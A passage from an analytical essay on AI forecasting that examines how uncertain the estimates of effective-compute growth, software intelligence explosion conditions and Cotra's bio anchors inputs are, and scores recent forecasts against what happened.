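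METR's measurements can't yet distinguish a single jump from a feedback loop in which better AI keeps speeding up research. According to Globaia's summary, forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect 2027 to bring about two years of progress at the old rate if the current pace holds, while their model gives four to five years with a feedback loop. At the old rate of 1.13 OOM per year, that is about 2.3 OOM without the loop and about 4.5 to 5.6 OOM with it, so the loop could cross a threshold 5 OOM away in roughly one year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) similarly finds that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

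### Nesov's objection to compounding

Every projection so far multiplies one year's efficiency gain by the next. Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI forecasting, objects that most algorithmic progress doesn't compound over many years. If a farm grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after, its total fruit production hasn't risen a thousandfold. Nesov thinks many algorithmic gains likewise apply only to the models and tests that matter at the time. A better filter for training text, for example, may stop helping when larger models need more text than the filter lets through.

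The objection applies to the efficiency term but not to the compute term, because cheaper hardware lowers the price of an operation whatever the operation is used for.

As evidence, Nesov cites a direct comparison in which an improved transformer was about five times as efficient as the original after six years, or 1.3× (0.12 OOM) a year. Using this rate in the worked example lowers total growth to 0.82 OOM a year, which reduces the five-year projection from 5.6 to 4.1 OOM and moves the threshold from 4.4 to 6.1 years away.

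The comparison leaves out mixture-of-experts designs and better data, so 1.3× is probably too low an estimate of all lasting progress. In reply to Nesov, another commenter noted that many important advances, including the transformer itself and training for reasoning, still help at larger scales. Some comparisons over periods of up to about three years also show gains of around 4× a year. These periods are too short to show whether gains compound over a decade, but the results suggest that Nesov's objection matters less for a three-year forecast.

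The objection is hard to express as a wider error range because, if it is right, every long projection is too high. The best remedy is to measure efficiency directly over a period as long as the forecast, by training old and new methods on the same task at the same scale. Patel and Han did this for public methods from 2019 and 2025 and found efficiency growing 1.57× a year at a small scale, which would put the threshold 5.6 years away.

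### Projecting with a changing rate

When the growth rate changes, the analyst adds up each year's growth until the total reaches D, instead of dividing D by g. Suppose compute growth stays at 5× for three years and then falls to 2.5×. The first three years provide 3.39 OOM, and the remaining 1.61 OOM takes another 1.9 years at the slower rate. The table shows the results of the same method for the other changes.

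| Assumption about growth | Years to gain 5 OOM |
|---|---|
| Total growth 1.9 times as fast from now on | 2.3 |
| Total growth 1.4 times as fast from now on | 3.2 |
| No change | 4.4 |
| Compute growth falls to 2.5× a year after three years | 4.9 |
| Training runs stop getting longer in May 2027 | 5.0 |
| Compute growth falls to 2.5× after three years and efficiency growth falls in proportion | 5.5 |
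| Only 1.3× a year of efficiency growth lasts | 6.1 |

Two of these dates fall before the original 90% range of 3.6 to 5.7 years, and one falls after it. The speedup would raise growth immediately, while a shortage of chips might take several years to slow it. A slowdown after three years doesn't change the date for a threshold 2 OOM away, because the constant rate reaches that threshold in 1.8 years. Widening s_g would treat speedups and slowdowns as equally likely at every horizon. A better simulation gives each scenario a probability and a starting date, then draws growth rates for that scenario.

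## Cases where the width of the range decides the conclusion

Many conclusions hold across a wide range. For example, effective compute is growing very fast whether the rate is 7.6× or 24× a year. The width matters most when a threshold lies inside the range, because the two ends then lead to opposite conclusions. One such case is whether AI research could keep speeding up without more chips or human researchers, a scenario forecasters call a software intelligence explosion.

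### Two conditions for an explosion

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats AI research as a set of tasks, only some of which AI can do. Better AI can help research by taking over tasks that only people could do before (capability) and by doing more work with the same chips on tasks it already does (efficiency). Efficiency here refers to running a trained system, not training one.

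An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes abundant, but the tasks that still need people limit progress on everything else. Capability gains alone would spread the same chips over more and more tasks, with no extra AI labour. Both also have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than enough AI labour for the next doubling, so progress accelerates. In natural-log rates,

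efficiency returns = efficiency growth ÷ growth in research staff = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

The capability condition is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and keeps only the share of its growth that comes from better software. The lengths of METR's test tasks then give a rough idea of how research work divides between short and long tasks. On the central estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The formula is

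capability returns = k × s × g_h ÷ ((1 − σ) × g_R) = 3.45

| Input | Central value | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | Lognormal |
| Growth in research staff, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | Log-uniform |
| Time-horizon growth, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | Lognormal |
| Software's share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | Uniform |
| How quickly work thins out at longer task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Log-uniform |
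| How easily one research task can replace another, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Uniform |

Tadepalli drew all six inputs 200,000 times:

| | Median | 95% range | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions for an explosion hold in 49% of draws. Only the efficiency condition fails in 37%, only the capability condition fails in 7%, and both fail in the remaining 7%.

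Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of draws from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. For capability, the central values give returns of 3.45, but the median draw gives 2.01, largely because the uniform and log-uniform distributions don't depend on the central estimates. The median draw of σ, for example, is about 0.42, while the central estimate is 0.61. A forecaster who believed the central values would choose different distributions and get a different percentage.

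The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. A shortage of that compute could prevent an explosion even if both returns were above 1, and no draw includes that possibility.

### A threshold near the centre

Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency grows 2.5× a year, and the efficiency condition requires about 2.4×. Because the two are so close, the conclusion depends on where the true efficiency rate lies in its range. When Tadepalli sorted the draws by efficiency growth, the share with an explosion rose from 0% in the slowest fifth to 85% in the fastest.

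Both figures follow from the input ranges. In the slowest fifth of draws, efficiency grows less than about 1.9× a year, which is too slow for almost any rate of staff growth in the range. In the fastest fifth, it grows more than about 3.6× a year, which is enough for every rate of staff growth. The 15% of these fastest draws that fail do so only on capability.

According to Tadepalli's Sobol indices, learning the true efficiency rate would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%, and the rest comes from interactions. Removing 45% of the variance of a 49% forecast leaves, on average, the variance of a forecast of about 16% or 84%.

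The efficiency condition is met in 56% of draws, and a wider range for efficiency growth would hardly change that share. The table shows the share for other versions of the efficiency input, with Tadepalli's input for staff growth unchanged.

| Efficiency growth | Share of draws meeting the efficiency condition |
|---|---|
| Tadepalli's pooled distribution | 56% |
| Exactly 0.92 | 62% |
| A true mixture of the same four sources | 57% |
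| The mixture without the scale-independent estimate | 69% |
| 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50× | 87% |

The true mixture is about two and a half times as wide as Tadepalli's distribution, but the share rises by only one percentage point, because a range centred near the threshold has about half its probability on each side, however wide it is. The share changes much more when the centre moves, as in the last two rows.

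The last row uses Anson Ho's best guess from Epoch AI's newsletter. That guess is about training efficiency, so it isn't a direct replacement. Ho argues that faster software progress would raise estimated returns several-fold, but also that the models behind those estimates ignore how much past progress depended on larger training runs. Weighing both points, Ho now considers an explosion less likely.

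The range for staff growth may also be too narrow. Tadepalli bases it mainly on headcounts at frontier labs since late 2022, but the paper's appendix also gives a growth rate of about 23% a year for research and engineering staff across the sector. Dividing efficiency growth by that rate would give returns of about 4.4, well above the top of the 95% range. Tadepalli acknowledges that the efficiency and staffing data also cover different periods.

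Other published estimates don't settle the question either. The ones Tadepalli lists have central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and most of their ranges include 1.

### Inputs that share METR's data

Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently because they come from "unrelated data sources", but the sources for three of them aren't quite unrelated. The time-horizon trend and the task lengths behind the central estimate of k both come from METR. Software's share of horizon growth comes from Whitfill and colleagues, who calculated algorithmic progress from METR's time horizons.

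Whitfill and colleagues calculate algorithmic progress by dividing horizon growth by its elasticity to compute, then subtracting compute growth. A faster horizon trend therefore means a larger software share. They used the older seven-month doubling time, but Tadepalli uses the faster trend since 2023. Putting the faster trend into their calculation, with the same elasticity and compute growing 4.5× a year, raises the software share from 0.46 to about 0.65 and capability returns from 3.45 to about 4.9.

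The capability condition hardly affects the result. Learning k would remove 2% of the variance, learning the software share 1%, and learning the horizon trend almost none. Those figures assume independent inputs, but the draws also show that the effect is small. Capability is the only obstacle to an explosion in 7% of draws, so even if the capability condition always held, the share with an explosion would rise only from 49% to 56%.

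Correlation could also lower the share of draws that meet the capability condition, because it widens the distribution of capability returns. If the horizon trend and the software share were perfectly correlated, the share of draws meeting the condition would drop by only about one percentage point. If k were also perfectly correlated with both, the drop would be about six points.

The software share also comes from a model that rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. But how the model divides past growth between compute and algorithms depends mainly on the measured elasticity, and two calculations from other data give similar shares, 0.40 and 0.52.

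A correlation between efficiency growth and staff growth would matter more, because these two inputs account for most of the uncertainty. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the errors would partly cancel in the ratio, and the 95% range for efficiency returns would narrow to about 0.54 to 2.1, which still includes 1.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden start from a later point, when AI has already automated all AI research, so they need no capability condition. They hold compute fixed, and progress in their model accelerates if returns to software research are above 1.

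They give these returns a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and conclude that progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating at first. The percentage follows from the range, because 58% of it lies above 1 on a log scale. Doubling the range's width on that scale would lower the percentage to 54%, and halving the width would raise it to 67%.

The median matters more, and it depends on a series of judgements. Davidson and Houlden began with data on computer vision and adjusted the estimate five times. For each step, the last column of the table shows what the chance of acceleration would have been if they had stopped there and set the range from a third of the median to three times the median, as they did at the end.

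| Step | Median returns | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Data on computer vision | 1.4 | 65% |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | 97% |
| Add improvements made after the main training | 4 | 100% |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | 100% |
| Hardware stays at a fixed scale | 1.7 | 74% |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 | 58% |

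Some of these adjustments have little evidence behind them. Leaving out the 1.45 factor for later improvements lowers the final median to about 0.83 and the chance of acceleration to 41%. Several adjustments that were all slightly too high could together produce an error that covers much of the threefold range on either side, so that range may be less cautious than it sounds.

Forethought estimates a chance of close to 60% that progress will accelerate. It separately estimates about a 60% chance that AI will make more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. The three-year estimate also depends on how much faster software progress becomes when AI takes over the research, which ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Davidson and Houlden assume that software causes half of all AI progress, so an eightfold speed-up lasting a year would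 produce four years of total progress. AI could therefore pass the three-year mark even if progress slowed from the start.

The largest explosions depend on another range, the distance to the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden put it at 6 to 16 OOM of further efficiency gains, which is 6 to 16 years of progress if effective compute grows 10× a year. At the worked example's 13.5× a year, it is about 5 to 14 years. Davidson and Houlden's conclusion that progress won't be 30 times as fast without a new paradigm depends on the upper end of this range. Since no draw contains more than 16 years of progress, the simulation cannot produce 30 years of progress in one year.

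### Is the estimate too elaborate?

In a public discussion of the study, one reader objected that the estimate is far more elaborate than the evidence behind it. For example, Davidson and Houlden guessed that a better learning algorithm than the human brain's might save a factor of 3 to 30. The reader asked why the upper end wasn't 300 or 3 million, and worried that the formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence. Another commenter argued that when the inputs are this uncertain, a plain guess would be better than a sophisticated calculation.

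Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that most of the paper is about estimating the inputs. Running the simulation makes the assumptions visible and lets others replace them. But Davidson agreed it was fair to call the range for the limits much too narrow, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

Davidson has the better argument about complexity, because a plain guess at the final answer would depend on the same unknown limits without showing them. The objection to the range is stronger. To estimate how far software could improve beyond the brain, Davidson and Houlden list seven possible sources of gain and sum the low ends and the high ends separately, which gives 4 to 14 OOM. They then cut the top to 10, partly because some gains might overlap. Finally, they add the 2 to 6 OOM between the first fully automated researchers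 and the brain, again summing the low ends and the high ends.

If the errors were independent, adding them in quadrature would instead give about 6.5 to 11.4 OOM beyond the brain, and about 10 to 16 in total, before any allowance for overlap. Very large explosions would then be more likely, because few draws would have nearby limits. But the guesses came from interviews about related questions, so their errors are probably correlated. The guesses may also share an error larger than any of the individual ranges, which was the reader's main concern.

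### Cotra's single growth rates

A forecast can have a wide final range and still leave out the most important uncertainty. In her 2020 "biological anchors" forecast, Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would have enough effective compute to train transformative AI. She based the compute requirement on comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain or all the computation in evolution, and her estimates of it spanned many orders of magnitude. Her median date was about 2050.

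The growth rates had no such spread. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that Cotra used a single value for growth in spending, a doubling every two years from 2025. In Cotra's model, the price of compute halved every 2.5 years. For algorithmic progress, a table in Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives Cotra's halving time as 2 to 3.5 years. Cotra chose a separate halving time for each biological comparison, so this is not an error range.

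Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly about algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 30% a year, but Epoch later estimated 200%, or 3× a year. Total effective compute grew 10.7× a year instead of the expected 3.6×.

Astral Codex Ten puts the distance to the threshold at about twelve orders of magnitude. Covering that distance takes 22 years at 3.6× a year and 12 years at 10.7×. Correcting only the algorithmic rate gives 13 years, so that input accounts for most of the difference. Epoch AI similarly says that Cotra's median may have been more than a decade too late because of the algorithmic rate. Astral Codex Ten also reports a recalculation that gives 2030, but this uses Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, whose original median was 2043.

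Cotra acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the part of the model that had received the least time. The main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, progress was instead faster on harder tasks, since matching AlexNet was an easy task with little room left for improvement.

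Marius Hobbhahn criticized Cotra's model as overconfident because it used fixed values for compute prices and algorithmic efficiency. Astral Codex Ten agrees that distributions might have revealed how much depended on these inputs. Distributions would have made a sensitivity analysis easier, but a range based on Cotra's sources would still have missed the later estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result halves every 7.6 months, while her sources gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. The range would have had to be wider to allow for the possibility that image classifiers and other narrow tasks were a poor guide.

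The explanation also depends on an uncertain figure. The wider interval for efficiency growth in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study goes as low as 1.5× a year. If efficiency grew that slowly, Cotra's 1.3× was nearly right.

### When 5th and 95th percentiles go in together

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute later ran Cotra's model with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. With the superforecasters' median inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of having enough compute for transformative AI by 2070, compared with Cotra's 46% by 2050.

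The analysis also has an "aggressive" case, with cheap hardware, high spending and fast algorithmic progress all at their extreme percentiles, and a "conservative" case with the opposite values. Hadshar treats the two results as the ends of a 90% interval. That would be right only if the errors in the three inputs were perfectly correlated. If the inputs were independent and equally uncertain, the interval would be 73% too wide and would contain the answer more than 99% of the time.

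An interval can miss the truth if its inputs are badly off, even if it is wider than those inputs justify. When Hadshar compared the tournament forecasts with Epoch's data in 2023, some were already wrong, although the participants had made them two years after Cotra made hers.

### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

The best test of stated ranges is how often outcomes fall inside them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that most underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

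Some of the errors were very large. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054, but Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

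Most of these figures are medians, which show that forecasts were centred too low but not how wide their ranges were. Todd does report personal ranges for a few questions. Three outcomes were inside those ranges or on course to be, and two were outside, both because progress was much faster than expected.

Two misses out of five are weak evidence that the ranges were too narrow. If Todd's ranges were well calibrated and the errors were independent, two or more misses would occur about 8% of the time with 90% ranges and 26% of the time with 80% ranges. The errors probably weren't independent, since a general speedup in AI would affect several questions at once, so the five outcomes provide less evidence than five independent ones would.

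A clear answer would take more forecasts. With 20 independent 90% ranges, five or more would miss only 4% of the time if the ranges were well calibrated, but 95% of the time if they covered only 60% of outcomes. The count alone wouldn't show whether the ranges were too narrow or in the wrong place. Misses on both sides would suggest that they were too narrow, while misses all on one side, like Todd's, suggest that the centres were wrong as well.

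Todd's explanation of the errors is more useful than the number of errors. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI progress would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the slower one. Todd often forecast a value halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. A forecaster in that position needs a range wide enough to include both trends, because the midpoint may be less likely than either. Todd also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise, since on a logarithmic scale an increase from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

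Other forecasts for the same period were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. The choice of forecasters and questions therefore strongly affects how bad the record looks.

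None of these questions was about effective compute. Benchmark scores can jump when a new training method suits a particular test, and revenue depends on customers as well as technology. Epoch's June 2020 reconstruction for training compute is a closer test. Later growth was above one of its 90% intervals and below the other. Even a check like this is difficult for algorithmic efficiency, because researchers still disagree about how fast it grew.
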